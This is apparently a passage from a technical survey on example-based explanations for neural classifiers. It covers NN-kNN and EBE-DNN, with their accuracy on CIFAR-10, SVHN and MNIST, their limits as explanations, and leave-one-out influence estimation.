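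1. A network turns the query and a sample of stored cases into lists of features.
2. The classifier calculates a weighted distance between the query and each case. The feature weights can differ from case to case.
3. Each case has a radius, learned in training. The case's activation is close to 1 if the query is very near it and falls to almost 0 if the query is outside the radius.
4. The classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight for that case, adds the results for each class, and predicts the class with the highest total.

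In symbols, the total for class k is

Σ over cases c in class k of v_c · σ*(b_c − Σⱼ w_cj δⱼ(q, c))

where v_c is the case's weight, b_c its radius, w_cj its weight for feature j, δⱼ the difference between the query and the case on that feature, and σ* the activation function.

Ye and colleagues compared it with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

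| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| NN-kNN and its feature network trained together, 500 cases per query | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| The same, 2,000 cases per query | 67.5% | 84.1% |
| Plain k-NN on the convolutional network's features | 64.7% | 86.9% |
| NN-kNN on the convolutional network's features | 58.5% | 75.0% |

When trained together with its feature network, NN-kNN almost matched the convolutional network. It did much worse on features from a pretrained network, so it is less suitable for explaining an existing model. The convolutional network had only two convolutional layers, so the comparison doesn't show that NN-kNN would match much larger networks, which are far more accurate on CIFAR-10.

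The cases that produce the output can still make a confusing explanation. The paper shows three examples from a five-class sentiment task, each with the two most activated cases. In two of the examples, neither case has the predicted label. For "I loved looking at this movie", NN-kNN correctly predicts "positive", but the two cases are labelled "very positive" and "negative". The total for "positive" must have come mostly from cases that the reader doesn't see. Ye and colleagues haven't yet tested the explanations on users.

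### Explaining the k-NN instead of the network

EBE-DNN, by Dong and colleagues, runs k-NN on the activations of a single layer of an already trained network. It measures similarity by cosine and gives each of the k neighbours one vote.

Dong and colleagues tested every convolutional layer of ResNet18 on three datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, EBE-DNN was more accurate than the original network when it used any of many layers, and middle layers did best. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as the original network with layers 16 and 19, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered much less than the choice of layer.

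The layer also affects which images the user sees. For a photograph of a blue car, early layers retrieved images with similar colours, middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and the deepest layers retrieved some vehicles that looked quite different.

EBE-DNN explains the k-NN classifier, not the network's own final layer, which has no part in the vote. The two aren't interchangeable even if their accuracy is similar, because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on as many as 20% of images. If a hospital acts on the original network's prediction but shows the neighbours from EBE-DNN, the explanation is post hoc again. To avoid this, the hospital would have to act on the k-NN's prediction.

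Even then, a case can vote without changing the prediction. If nine of ten neighbours are cats, removing any one of them leaves the prediction the same. The network also learned its features from the whole training set, so images outside the retrieved neighbours helped determine which cases were retrieved. Deleting a case from the case base removes its vote, but the network still keeps what it learned from that case.

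There is some evidence that the two effects are correlated. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* describes work by Jia and colleagues, who calculated leave-one-out influence for a k-NN classifier built on a network's features. This method ranked training examples similarly to ordinary leave-one-out, without the need to retrain the network. To check whether an important case affected the decision, a developer can retrain the network without it, preferably several times and with any near-duplicates also removed.
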